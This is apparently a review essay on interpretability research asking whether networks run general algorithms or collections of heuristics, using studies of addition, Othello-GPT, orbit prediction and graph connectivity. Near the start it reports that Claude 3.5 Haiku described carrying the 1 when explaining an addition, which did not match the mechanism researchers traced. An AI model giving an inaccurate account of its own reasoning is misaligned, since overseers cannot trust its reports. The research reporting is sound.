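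In a 2025 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers at Anthropic reported finding similar parts in Claude 3.5 Haiku and called them heuristics. They traced the model's addition of 36 and 59 through two parallel paths. One path estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The part for "6 plus 9" also helped the model complete a citation of volume 36 of a journal, where adding 36 to 1959 gives the year. When the researchers replaced that part with the one for "9 plus 9", the year changed from 1995 to 1998. Asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described carrying the 1, which did not match the paths they had traced.

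This kind of reuse is some evidence for a general procedure, and Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found much more of it in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model first computed 6 + 8 = 14, and converted 14 to February only in later layers. When they copied the relevant activity from a month question into an ordinary addition, the model gave the predicted sum over 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. Even when the model had named the wrong month, the copied activity produced the right sum 63% of the time.

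The same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of one layer, worked on numbers, months, weekdays and hours. They fell into separate groups, each responsible for one period. This is hard to reconcile with a set of unrelated rules for arithmetic prompts. But the researchers had to amplify the signal to ten times its natural strength to control the answer through the circles, and Goodfire describes the account as incomplete.

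Nikankin and colleagues had already answered an earlier version of the argument, which was based on a model fine-tuned for addition. They accept that circular features matter but consider them one part of a more complex mechanism, because many other features and heuristics contribute across the four operations. The helix paper came later, but the weaker results on multiplication fit their view.

The disagreement is partly about what to call the same findings. Beckmann and Queloz cite Nikankin and colleagues, along with the helix paper, as evidence that language models add by using several periods at once. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) explains a different task through combinations of heuristics, but acknowledges that such high-level accounts do not uniquely identify the mechanism. Choosing better between the descriptions requires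 a test for when a collection of rules is an algorithm.

### An adder made of separate checks

Theorists who study parallel circuits have met the same problem. Column addition is slow because each column has to wait for the carry from the column to its right. A constant-depth adder takes the same small number of steps however long the numbers are, so it has to find all the carries at once. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the digits in column $i$, counted from the right and starting at 0. A 1 carries into column $i$ exactly when there is some column $j$ to its right with

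$$a_j + b_j \geq 10 \quad \text{and} \quad a_k + b_k \geq 9 \;\text{ for every } k \text{ with } j < k < i.$$

Column $j$ produces the carry, and every column in between passes it on, as the tens do in 147 + 255.

The circuit makes a separate check for each pair of columns, all at the same time. Three-digit numbers need 6 checks and twenty-digit numbers need 210. A researcher who found one of these checks inside a network, such as "the units add to at least 10 and the tens to at least 9", could reasonably call it a heuristic. No component goes through the columns in order, but the condition above generates every check for numbers of any length, and the circuit's answers are always right. The lookahead shortcut in Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B amounts to keeping only the checks in which $j$ is the next column.

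A circuit accepts inputs of only one size, so adding numbers of every length takes a family of circuits. If the circuits in a family could be unrelated, the family could solve problems that no program can solve, because each circuit could have the answers for its own size built in. Theorists therefore often require a family to be uniform, meaning that one program can generate the circuit for any size. By this standard, a bag of heuristics amounts to an algorithm if a short program can generate its rules, and that program is the algorithm.

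The number of rules also matters. A lookup table for adding three-digit numbers has a short description too ("for every pair, write down the sum"), but it needs 810,000 entries, while the adder needs 6 carry checks and a little work in each column.

A trained network comes in one size, so researchers cannot inspect a whole family of circuits. They can instead write down a recipe for generating neurons, replace the network's neurons with ones the recipe generates, and see whether the network still works. This would help in checking an inference network for slanted estimates, because any component the recipe does not generate would need its own explanation. If the rules have no common recipe, a slanted rule would not stand out, because thousands of other rules would need their own explanations too.

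### Replacing neurons with a formula

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. Earlier researchers had described two apparently different mechanisms for modular addition: the "clock", which computes the position of the sum, and the "pizza", which averages the positions of the two numbers. McCracken and colleagues found the same kind of neuron in both. Each first-layer neuron follows a wave of one frequency and is active only when the right answer belongs to a particular set of numbers. Many wrong answers belong to some of these sets, but the right answer gets the highest total when the network adds up the neurons' contributions.

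This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which gives conditions under which remainders identify a number. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The networks use a looser version that works even when the length of the loop is prime and has no useful divisors. This version uses a few randomly chosen frequencies and, for each one, neurons whose waves peak in different places.

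McCracken and colleagues also proved how many frequencies are enough. With $m$ random frequencies on a loop of $n$ numbers, the right answer scores $m$, and it leads every other answer by more than $\delta m$ with probability at least $\rho$ if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2 - 2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}.$$

On a loop of 113 numbers, six frequencies are enough to give the right answer a 90% chance of leading by more than a tenth of its score. Thirteen are enough on a loop of a million, so the recipe stays short as the problem grows.

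In networks without attention layers, fitted waves could replace the neurons in every layer while accuracy stayed at 100%. Later layers of transformers needed a slightly richer formula. If a set of rules counts as an algorithm when one short description covers them all, these networks run an algorithm, even though each neuron on its own looks like a narrow rule.

GPT-J's result of about 75% comes from a similar test, but it is weaker than the percentage suggests because Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula has 27 adjustable numbers for each neuron, or about 124,000 for all 4,587 neurons. The basic neuron in McCracken and colleagues' account needs only a frequency, two phases and a strength. GPT-J's neurons clearly have something in common, but nobody has yet reduced them to a recipe as short as the one for modular addition.

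The answer may also differ from one network to another. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that in models trained on addition from scratch, how numbers are split into tokens determines whether circular structure appears. When each number is a single token, several strategies work, and the representations depend on the optimizer.

### Exact shortcuts

An exact procedure can be hard to recognise because it skips the steps that researchers expect. Someone who presses a light switch 16 times can work out whether the light is on by keeping track of it after each press, or by just counting the presses and checking whether the total is even. Counting gives the right answer for any number of presses.

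*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) studies a general form of this task. A network has to predict the combined effect of $k$ operations from a group, which is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the turns of a Rubik's cube. A two-layer network has to combine all $k$ at once. For addition on a loop of $n$ numbers, the paper's construction needs $(k+1)2^{k-1}\lfloor n/2 \rfloor$ neurons. On a 12-hour clock, that is 36 neurons for adding two numbers and 33,792 for adding ten.

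A recurrent network, which reads one element at a time, can avoid this growth by keeping a running total. A deeper network can combine 16 elements in four layers by merging neighbouring pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on. For some groups, transformers might need fewer layers still if they use shortcuts based on the group's structure. Marchetti and colleagues do not determine when training favours such shortcuts.

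These methods can all give the same answers, but they produce different intermediate results. When adding 3, 5, 4 and 6, a network that works step by step should contain the running totals 8 and 12, while one that works in pairs should contain the sums 8 and 10. Researchers can look for these values with probes and activation patching. Marchetti and colleagues found some evidence of step-by-step structure in trained recurrent networks.

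Failing to find an expected intermediate result does not show that a network has no algorithm. For example, researchers may have failed to find a stored carry in Llama3.1-8B because the network adds remainders on several circles, which doesn't require one.

### Rules with a missing case

Another way to compare the two readings is to leave part of a rule out of training. Gray's *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) used a row of 101 cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every step, a cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s, and otherwise becomes 0. This rule has eight cases, and Gray removed all direct feedback on one of them.

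Suppose the missing case is 101, which gives 0. The three most similar patterns, 001, 111 and 100, all give 1. A method that judges new cases by their similarity to old ones will therefore get 101 wrong. Gray proved this for several standard methods.

A two-layer transformer could still work out the missing case, because Gray trained it to predict four steps in a row. A wrong value in a hidden position causes errors in later positions where the network does get feedback. The network succeeded in 8 of 80 short training runs, and in 47 of 60 longer runs on cases where it had at first failed. On a different rule with 32 cases, 8 of them hidden, it succeeded in all ten runs. It never succeeded on that rule when it had to predict only one step.

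These results rule out a bag of heuristics in which every rule covers only inputs similar to its training examples, but not a table with eight separate entries. Two steps are enough to determine the missing value, so the network could have learned it from the indirect evidence as one more entry. Gray also fitted a polynomial to two successful networks and recovered the odd-number rule. But that polynomial has eight coefficients, so it can match any rule with eight cases. As Gray also notes, the fit identifies the function the networks compute without showing how they compute it.

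A second experiment better separates the readings. Gray trained a transformer on problems that apply two operators in a row to whole numbers. There were seven operators, and training covered 48 of the 49 possible pairs. A network with a separate rule for each pair would have no rule for the missing pair, and two of the simpler methods Gray tried for comparison scored 0% on it. The transformer beat every comparison method on the missing pair, whichever pair Gray left out.

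Gray then changed the numbers in some problems so that they fitted a different second operator. The network output the new operator in 77 to 100% of cases, depending on the operator. When Gray changed the numbers that determined the first operator, the network's answer for the second stayed the same at least 94% of the time. The network had apparently learned the operators as parts it could recombine, although accuracy roughly halved when the training examples left out the intermediate steps. Gray's experiments show that training can produce such parts in a small transformer, but they don't establish when this happens in large language models.

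## Othello and planetary orbits: accurate predictions from local rules

Whether a move in Othello is legal can depend on everything that has happened in the game, whereas a sum depends on only two numbers. Two players take turns on a 64-square board that starts with two black and two white discs in the centre. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that a straight line of the opponent's discs lies between the new disc and another of the player's own. The discs in between then change colour. A game lasts at most 60 moves, and a disc can change colour many times.

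Othello-GPT is a transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to continue lists of Othello moves. It has 8 layers and 25.3 million parameters, and it was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, according to *From States to Dynamics* (2026). Its input is only the names of the squares played, such as C3, C4, D5, without the rules or the state of the board. Random games contain no strategy, so the best it can do is predict which moves are legal. Garg (2026) found in *How High Is 0.6?* that it predicted a legal move in 99.94% of positions.

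### The board inside the network

Li and colleagues trained probes to read the colour of each square from the network's activity. Linear probes, the simplest kind, were wrong more than 20% of the time, while more complex ones were wrong 1.7 to 4.6% of the time in the deeper layers. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, argued that the network does store the board in a simple form, with each disc labelled "mine" if it belongs to the player about to move and "theirs" if it belongs to the opponent, rather than black or white. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that linear probes using these labels are more than 99% accurate from about the middle of the network onward.

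Some of that accuracy is possible without tracking flips, because many discs never change colour. Garg built a baseline that uses who played on each square and when, but ignores flips. It got about 80% of squares right. The linear probe for black and white got only 74%, so its score is no evidence that the network tracks flips. The probe for "mine" and "theirs" got 99%, far above the baseline.

The network also uses this board. If researchers add the vector for "mine" at a square that holds one of "theirs", the network's predictions shift towards legal moves on the edited board. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) notes that editing a single layer has some effect, and editing several works better. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained similar networks on two games with different rules at once. A probe trained on one game could edit the board of the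 other almost as well as that game's own probe, so the networks had not built a separate board for each set of rules.

Othello-GPT has to compute the state of the board from the moves, and then the legal moves from the board. A program could do both in a few lines of code. In 2024, researchers investigated whether Othello-GPT does anything similar, and found many rules that each apply to a small part of the board.

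### One rule for one column

The most fully traced rule concerns the square A4 and the three squares below it in the same column, B4, C4 and D4. If A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, the network shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". D4 is one of the four starting squares, so it always holds a disc.

Suppose White plays A4 when B4 and C4 are black and D4 is white. The two black discs turn white. Black moves next, so A4, B4 and C4 all count as "theirs", and the rule is right. Now suppose White plays A4 to capture discs along the top row instead, when D4 is black and no white disc closes off the column further down. B4 and C4 stay black, so they are still "mine", but the rule shifts them towards "theirs" anyway because it doesn't depend on how the line ends.

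The working note *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* traces the rule through 50 games. Neuron 421 in layer 1 (layers are numbered 0 to 7) carries it out. The neuron activates when A4 is played, and its vector points towards "theirs" at all three squares. In six of the games B4 or C4 was empty, and the neuron correctly stayed inactive. When B4 is empty, neuron 377 in layer 0 suppresses neuron 421. If B4 has already been played, three attention heads carry that information forward and switch neuron 377 off. The note does not trace the matching check for C4.

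In seven other games, B4 or C4 was occupied but should have been "mine", and neuron 421 misfired. The network still arrived at the right board every time, in layer 1 in one game, layer 3 in four games and layer 4 in two. More generally, the team found that the network's estimate for a square often rises and falls through the first five layers before it settles, as one would expect if many unreliable rules were raising and lowering it.

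The evidence for this rule is good, but in the one example that the note traces in detail, the rule accounts for only 20 to 25% of the shift towards "theirs" at C4. Two other neurons that also respond to the column below A4 contributed more. The rule also doesn't carry over to other parts of the board, so the network needs separate neurons to do the same job in other columns.

### From the board to the legal moves

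The second half of the problem is simpler, because a move is legal whenever one of a fixed list of patterns is on the board. For example, A4 is legal if it is empty, B4 and C4 are "theirs" and D4 is "mine". Three lines lead away from a corner, and each can hold one to six opposing discs before the closing disc, so a corner has 18 patterns. Other squares have 15 to 18, and the whole board has 1,036.

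The team treated each neuron as a detector that gives the answer "yes" when its activation is above a threshold. They scored it with

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R},$$

where the precision $P$ is the share of its "yes" answers that are correct and the recall $R$ is the share of real cases it catches. Across 60,000 positions, 610 neurons scored above 0.99 as detectors of a group of patterns that all make the same move legal. Neurons of this quality in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of the 1,036 patterns. Lowering the bar to 0.9 raised the coverage to 90.6%.

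Ablation showed that these neurons affect the output, though not always in the same direction. In layers 3 to 6, switching off a pattern neuron lowered the probability of its move by an average of 1.5% and hardly changed the others. In layer 7, the last layer, switching one off raised the probability of its move by an average of 15%, which means these neurons lower the probability of legal moves. The team guesses that this evens out the scores, since every legal move should get the same probability in random games.

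A different group of neurons responds to the move number, almost regardless of which moves the players have made. The move number helps predict legal moves because players can't reach a corner in the first few moves, and corners and edges are more often legal late in the game. A program for checking legal moves would never need this shortcut, though nobody has worked out how much the network relies on these neurons.

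Singh and colleagues, including two members of the 2024 team, later automated the search. They fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to each neuron's activity. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, the tree accounted for more than 70% of the variation. The network still predicted legal moves well when they replaced such neurons with their trees, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed the neurons instead.

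They also tested individual patterns. For each square, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, then switched off the neurons that detect one of them. For squares outside the central 16, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions with the targeted pattern, compared with 8% of positions with the other one. This shows that the neurons do what their trees describe. But in about two-thirds of the targeted positions, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so Singh and colleagues conclude that they are missing other mechanisms that support it.

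### Eight layers and sixty moves

The 2024 team's best guess was that Othello-GPT is a bag of independent heuristics, but they could not rule out that it also contains a single short algorithm they had not found.

Some later evidence fits their account less well. In a bachelor's thesis, *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar (2025) looked for neurons that each handle one kind of flip. One neuron in layer 1, for instance, seemed to respond when a disc on H7, G6 or F5 flips the diagonal back to C2. Maar matched neurons to many such rules. For each move, he then switched off all the neurons in the MLP layer except those matched to the rules that applied. If the account were right, the network should still have flipped the correct discs. In most layers it did no better than with all the neurons switched off. The exceptions were later layers, where many more neurons had been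 left on.

Maar calls this mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules. That seems about right, because he tested only one family of rules and warns that his code may contain a bug.

He had more success with the attention heads. Many of them attend only to one player's moves, and they seem to copy each disc's colour from earlier points in the game. Recent moves and moves that flipped the disc count for more. The result is roughly a weighted average of the colours the disc has had, which the MLP layers can then update for the latest move. This description correctly predicted 82% of the colours that the attention layers wrote, and up to 97% for some layers, squares and stages of the game. It is only approximate, but the same description applies to the whole board, unlike the rule for A4.

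Othello-GPT's limited depth is also a reason to expect a messy solution. The obvious program replays the game, and each of up to 60 steps needs the finished board from the step before. Othello-GPT has only eight layers. Its attention heads can use information from earlier moves, but each layer can read only what lower layers computed there. If the network finishes computing the board after move 19 in layer 5, the computation for move 20 can't use that board until layer 6. To finish its own board in layer 5, it has to rely on unfinished results from earlier moves, which are probably right but not certain.

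This rules out a faithful replay of the game, but not every compact method. One sentence of the rules generates all 1,036 patterns, so the neurons that detect them could be parts of a parallel algorithm, like the carry checks in a constant-depth adder. The rule for A4 is harder to explain this way, because an exact procedure would not include a step that is wrong in 7 of 50 games and needs correcting.

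### Testing a network on new tasks

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) approached the question by studying how a network learns new tasks, without examining its internals. Many different functions fit any small set of examples, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to settle on some of them rather than others. If a network has learned to represent a game by the state of the board, then after learning a new task about the board, it should give the same answer for two games that lead to the same board, even if the moves came in a different order.

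Their inductive bias probe tests this by fine-tuning, which means training a finished network a little further on a new task. For Othello, they gave each possible board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned the network on 100 labelled games. Then they recorded its answers on other games, and repeated the whole procedure with 100 sets of labels. Let $\phi(x)$ be the board after the moves $x$, and $\hat m_D(x)$ the network's answer after fine-tuning on the dataset $D$. The two scores are based on

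$$R = \Pr\left[\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \,\middle|\, \phi(x) = \phi(x')\right]$$
$$S = 1 - \Pr\left[\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \,\middle|\, \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\right]$$

and rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. $R$ is high if the network gives the same answer for the same board, and $S$ is high if it separates different boards. Both are necessary, since a network that always answered 1 would do perfectly on the first.

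In the simplest test, a walker on a line of two to five positions could move left, move right or stay put. Every network trained on these walks predicted only legal moves. The probe's scores were high for short lines but fell as the line grew longer. At five positions, a transformer scored 0.48 for $R$ and 0.68 for $S$, while an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

For Othello they used a 12-layer transformer, whose top prediction was legal 99.9% of the time. They compared it with the same architecture starting from random weights, both on the probe and on three ordinary tasks that depend only on the board:

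| Test | Trained on Othello first | Random starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| $R$, same board | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| $S$, different boards | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Which colour has more discs | 95.6% | 75.4% |
| Which half of the board has more black discs | 96.5% | 85.5% |
| Whether Black leads on the edges | 99.6% | 96.7% |

Training on Othello did not give the transformer any bias towards the board, as measured by the probe. Vafa and colleagues partly explain this by showing that the network separated different boards with exactly the same legal moves much less well (0.46) than boards with different legal moves (0.62). It seems to generalise partly by which moves are legal, which is all its original training required. But the last three rows show that training on Othello helped a lot with ordinary questions about the board, so the network had learned something useful about it despite the low scores.

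### A law of gravity for every sample

In the paper's best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each given as a list of positions over time. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 means that predictions account for all the variation. In the simulations, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities determine a planet's next position. When the researchers fine-tuned the network on simple functions of these quantities, it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

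They then fine-tuned it to predict the force of gravity, and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. Newton's law is

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the program found

$$F \propto \left(\sin\left(\frac{1}{\sin(r - 0.24)}\right) + 1.45\right) \cdot \frac{1}{\frac{1}{r} + m_2}.$$

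For another sample, it found $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not depend on distance. The five samples gave five different formulas. The same program found Newton's law every time when it was used with a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, so the task was feasible.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had separate heuristics for separate tasks, and they cite Nikankin and colleagues' work on arithmetic and the 2024 work on Othello in support. This conclusion describes the network's behavior, not its internal mechanism. The formula search returns its best fit to any set of predictions, even disorderly ones, so a strange formula shows that the predictions do not follow Newton's law. It is not evidence that the network contains that formula or any other.

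The probe as a whole has the same limit, because it measures what a network does after further training, and the result depends on that training as well as on what the network had already learned. With 10 labelled examples instead of 100, the Othello transformer scored 0.86 for $R$ and 0.36 for $S$. With 500, it scored 0.58 and 0.85. A network could also compute the board exactly in its middle layers and still score badly if fine-tuning relied on other features closer to the output. A low score is evidence that a network does not readily reuse a given description of the world, but finding out what it computes instead requires examining its internals.

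Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked inside the network and attributed the planetary result largely to the set-up. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues found that the published network had only a blurred map of space, too poor to give reliable distances. They trained new transformers on a simpler version of the problem, with exact coordinates and a little noise added to the inputs.

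These networks learned different things depending on how many past positions they could use. When a network could use only the last two, linear probes could read the force of gravity from its activity almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.999). When it could use 100, probes recovered the force less well (about 0.9) but could read the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly (0.998). The 100-position network apparently fits an ellipse to the path so far and continues it, as Johannes Kepler might have done before Newton. It also predicted orbits more accurately.

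An ellipse is a short, general description of every orbit in the data, yet a network that used it could fail a test for Newton's law. Failing that test is therefore weak evidence that a network relies on a patchwork of local rules. Liu and colleagues' evidence is also limited, because they used only probes and did not intervene on the network's representations of forces or ellipses.

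## Graph search: an algorithm and a shortcut in the same weights

We don't know how much of Othello-GPT follows a general procedure and how much consists of local rules, because nobody has managed to separate the two. Researchers have separated them for a simpler task, deciding whether a path links two points. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) split the weights of small transformers into a part that carries out a correct algorithm and a part that carries out a shortcut, and worked out which training examples strengthen each part.

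### Connectivity by multiplication

A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some pairs of them. Two nodes are connected if a path of any length leads from one to the other. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 in row $i$, column $j$ if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$ or if $i = j$, and a 0 otherwise. The entry in row $i$, column $j$ of the matrix power $A^k$ is the number of $k$-step walks from $i$ to $j$, where each step follows an edge or stays at the same node.

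Suppose that edges join node 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4, and that node 5 has no edges. The row for node 1 changes as follows:

| Matrix | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Node 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $A^2$ | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $A^3$ | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

After three steps, every node connected to node 1 has a positive number, and node 5 stays at 0 however high the power. An algorithm can therefore compute a high enough power and answer "connected" wherever the entry is above 0. The power must be at least the graph's diameter, the greatest distance between any two connected nodes, which is 3 here.

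### Right on random graphs, wrong on chains

Ye and colleagues first trained ordinary two-layer transformers to work out from a graph's adjacency matrix which pairs of nodes are connected by a path. The training set contained a billion random 20-node graphs, in which each possible edge had an 8% chance of being present. An answer counted as correct only if the network got every pair right.

The networks were almost perfect on new random graphs. Their accuracy was close to zero on graphs made of either two separate chains of ten nodes or two separate cliques of ten nodes (groups in which every node has an edge to every other). Adding layers and trying many training settings didn't help.

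The likely cause is a rule based on degree, the number of edges a node has. In a random graph, nodes with many edges mostly belong to the same large connected group, so guessing that two such nodes are connected is usually right. In the two cliques, every node has nine edges, so the rule also guesses that nodes in different cliques are connected. In the two chains, nearly every node has two edges, so degree is almost useless for telling whether two nodes are in the same chain.

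### How far each layer can reach

The architecture might have been too weak for the task. To check, Ye and colleagues analysed a simplified model, the Disentangled Transformer, which has no MLP layers. Each attention layer appends its output to what is already there instead of adding it, which makes the computation easier to trace. The network starts with $h = [I, A]$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and each layer appends

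$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h W h^\top)\,h,$$

where $n$ is the number of nodes, $W$ contains the layer's weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. At the end, the network adds up all the $n \times n$ blocks in $h$ and answers "connected" wherever the total is positive.

If $W$ is the identity matrix, the layer multiplies three copies of $h$ together. A block containing $A^m$ then produces $A^m A^m A^m = A^{3m}$, so each layer triples the distance the network can cover. One layer covers 3 steps, two cover 9, and $L$ layers solve every graph with diameter up to $3^L$. The ten-node chains have a diameter of 9, so two layers are enough.

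Ye and colleagues also proved that no choice of weights does better, provided that no weight is negative and the graph has enough nodes (23 are enough for two layers). Suppose some layer gives a positive score to two nodes that aren't connected. Without negative weights, no later layer can cancel that score, so it becomes a wrong answer. Only a few nodes cause the mistake, which leaves room to copy them into a new graph and arrange the others in a chain of length $3^L + 1$. The network then fails on a graph of that diameter. If no layer makes such a mistake, information can spread at most three times as far with each layer, and the network misses the connection between the two ends of the chain.

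The limit also appeared in trained networks, even though training allowed negative weights. Two-layer Disentangled Transformers were at least 99% accurate on connected pairs up to 9 steps apart, and three-layer ones on pairs up to 27 steps apart. Both were unreliable beyond those distances. Ordinary two-layer transformers also had a limit of 9 steps.

### Two channels in one matrix

Renaming the nodes of a graph doesn't change which ones are connected, so a network has no reason to treat node 7 differently from node 12. Ye and colleagues proved that if every layer respects this symmetry, and no weight is negative, each $n \times n$ block of $W$ has the form

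$$aI + bJ,$$

where $J$ is a matrix of ones. The reason is that renaming can move any entry on the diagonal to any other place on the diagonal, and any entry off it to any other place off it. Each block can therefore contain only two different values.

The $aI$ part is the algorithmic channel. It gives $A I A = A^2$, where $A$ is the adjacency matrix, and its entries are positive only for nodes at most two steps apart. The $bJ$ part is the heuristic channel. It gives $A J A$, whose entry for nodes $i$ and $j$ is $d_i d_j$, where $d_i$ is the sum of row $i$, or the node's degree plus one. This score is positive for every pair and highest for pairs of nodes with many edges. In the five-node example, the row sums are 2, 3, 3, 2 and 1, so the heuristic channel gives nodes 1 and 5 a score of 2 × 1 = 2, while the algorithmic channel correctly gives them 0.

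Networks trained from random weights came close to this form without any constraint. Ye and colleagues measured each channel's share of the sum of the squared weights as they trained a one-layer network on random graphs of eight nodes. Both shares grew for about the first 200 of 10,000 steps. After that, the algorithmic share kept growing and the heuristic share shrank, but the finished network was still a mixture.

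### Why examples that are too hard strengthen the shortcut

In Ye and colleagues' analysis, a score $z$ becomes a probability of connection $\phi = 1 - e^{-\alpha z}$, where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Let $D_{ij}$ be the amount by which strengthening the heuristic channel slightly would raise the score of nodes $i$ and $j$. The resulting change in the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces, is the average over all training graphs of

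$$\alpha\left[\sum_{\text{unconnected}} D_{ij} \;-\; \sum_{\text{connected}} \frac{1-\phi_{ij}}{\phi_{ij}}\, D_{ij}\right].$$

Training weakens the shortcut if this quantity is positive and strengthens it if negative. Each unconnected pair counts against the shortcut with a weight of 1. Each connected pair counts in its favour, with a weight that depends on the probability the network already gives to the pair being connected. The weight is 0.01 at a probability of 99%, 1 at 50%, and 99 at 1%.

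At the start of training, most connected pairs have low probabilities, so the shortcut grows. The algorithmic channel then learns to handle the nearby pairs, their weights fall almost to zero, and the false connections begin to shrink the shortcut. But the algorithmic channel gives a score of 0 to any pair more than $3^L$ steps apart, however long training lasts. Only the shortcut can raise the probability of such a pair. Until it does, the pair's weight stays very large, so a few of these pairs can outweigh many false connections.

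The proof is narrower than this explanation. It assumes non-negative weights, the two-channel form and this particular loss. It shows that the shortcut disappears if the first sum outweighs the second, but not that removing the hard examples always makes this happen, so the case for removing them rests partly on experiments.

### Removing the shortcut with training data

The experiments support it fairly well. When Ye and colleagues trained the one-layer network only on graphs with a diameter of at most 3, the algorithmic share rose to nearly 100%. An ordinary two-layer transformer trained only on graphs with a diameter of at most 9 could solve the two chains that the earlier networks had failed on, and it did better on the two cliques.

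Training only on graphs that are too easy causes a different problem. One-layer networks trained on diameters of at most 2 solved short chains but failed on longer ones that were still within their capacity. Those trained on diameters of at most 4 struggled on both. The best training set therefore includes graphs at the network's capacity but none beyond it. Building such a set is practical when a program can measure difficulty as a distance. It would be much harder for a language model, because nobody can state its capacity so exactly.

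A small number of graphs beyond capacity did no visible harm, and networks still scored perfectly on two-chain graphs as long as the algorithmic share was above roughly 90%. A network can therefore pass this test with up to about a tenth of its squared weights outside the algorithm. That remainder is visible in the weights but not in the test score.

Such a remainder can become important later. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, studied a transformer that applies the same layer again and again, so that it can use more repetitions on harder graphs. Under symmetry assumptions like those above, its state after $t$ repetitions is

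$$H_t = E + \gamma^{(3^t-1)/2}\left(P^{3^t} - E\right).$$

Here $P$ is a rescaled adjacency matrix, and $E$ has the same value in every position, so it contains no information about the graph. With $\gamma = 1$, the network computes pure matrix powers. Training usually leaves $\gamma$ slightly below 1, because a limited number of repetitions leaves the calculation unfinished and a small pull towards $E$ reduces the error. If $\gamma$ were 0.999, the factor in front of the bracket would be 0.99 after three repetitions, 0.69 after six and 0.04 after eight.

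Yang and colleagues trained such a network with three repetitions on chains of four nodes. With six repetitions, it solved chains of 16 nodes perfectly. It missed connections with fewer repetitions and created false ones with more. The bias was already in the weights, but it was too weak to change any answer until the network ran for longer.

### Merging sets of reachable nodes

Ye and colleagues could read the algorithm from the weights because they had simplified the network. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) tried to recover an algorithm from a transformer closer to the usual design, with six layers and one attention head per layer. Given a list of one-way edges, a start node and a goal node, the transformer had to name the next node on a path to the goal. They measured a problem's difficulty by its lookahead, roughly the number of steps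 the network must search to find the right branch.

How well a network learned to search also depended on its training data. Most random graphs needed a lookahead of only 1 or 2, and a network trained on them did badly on longer searches. Saparov and colleagues then built a set with equal numbers of graphs at each lookahead, designed so that simple heuristics would not help. A network trained on 883 million of these examples was almost perfect on every type of graph they tested, with up to 41 nodes.

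To extract the algorithm, the researchers ran the network on one problem and changed its attention weights one at a time, to zero or to a large value. They marked a weight as important if changing it clearly lowered the score of the network's answer. They did the same in earlier layers, where they also marked weights that affected the important ones in the last layer. To find out what information each important weight depended on, they then replaced one node's label in the input or blanked out one token's position. Finally, a program linked these operations into a diagram of how information travelled from the first layer to the answer.

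The diagrams fitted a method that Saparov and colleagues call path merging. Each node stores a set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer merges sets that overlap. Suppose one-way edges lead from 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4 and 4 to 5. After the first layer, node 1 stores {1, 2} and node 2 stores {2, 3}. The second layer merges these sets, so node 1 stores {1, 2, 3}, while node 3 stores {3, 4, 5}. The third layer merges those two sets, and node 1 stores all five nodes. The distance covered can double with each layer, and the network merges sets for all nodes at once.

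Saparov and colleagues looked for path merging in 2,000 problems kept out of training, 100 for each lookahead. They counted a problem as explained if an unbroken series of merges carried information about every node on the path to the final answer. They found path merging in almost all of the problems for the trained networks, but not for a network with random weights.

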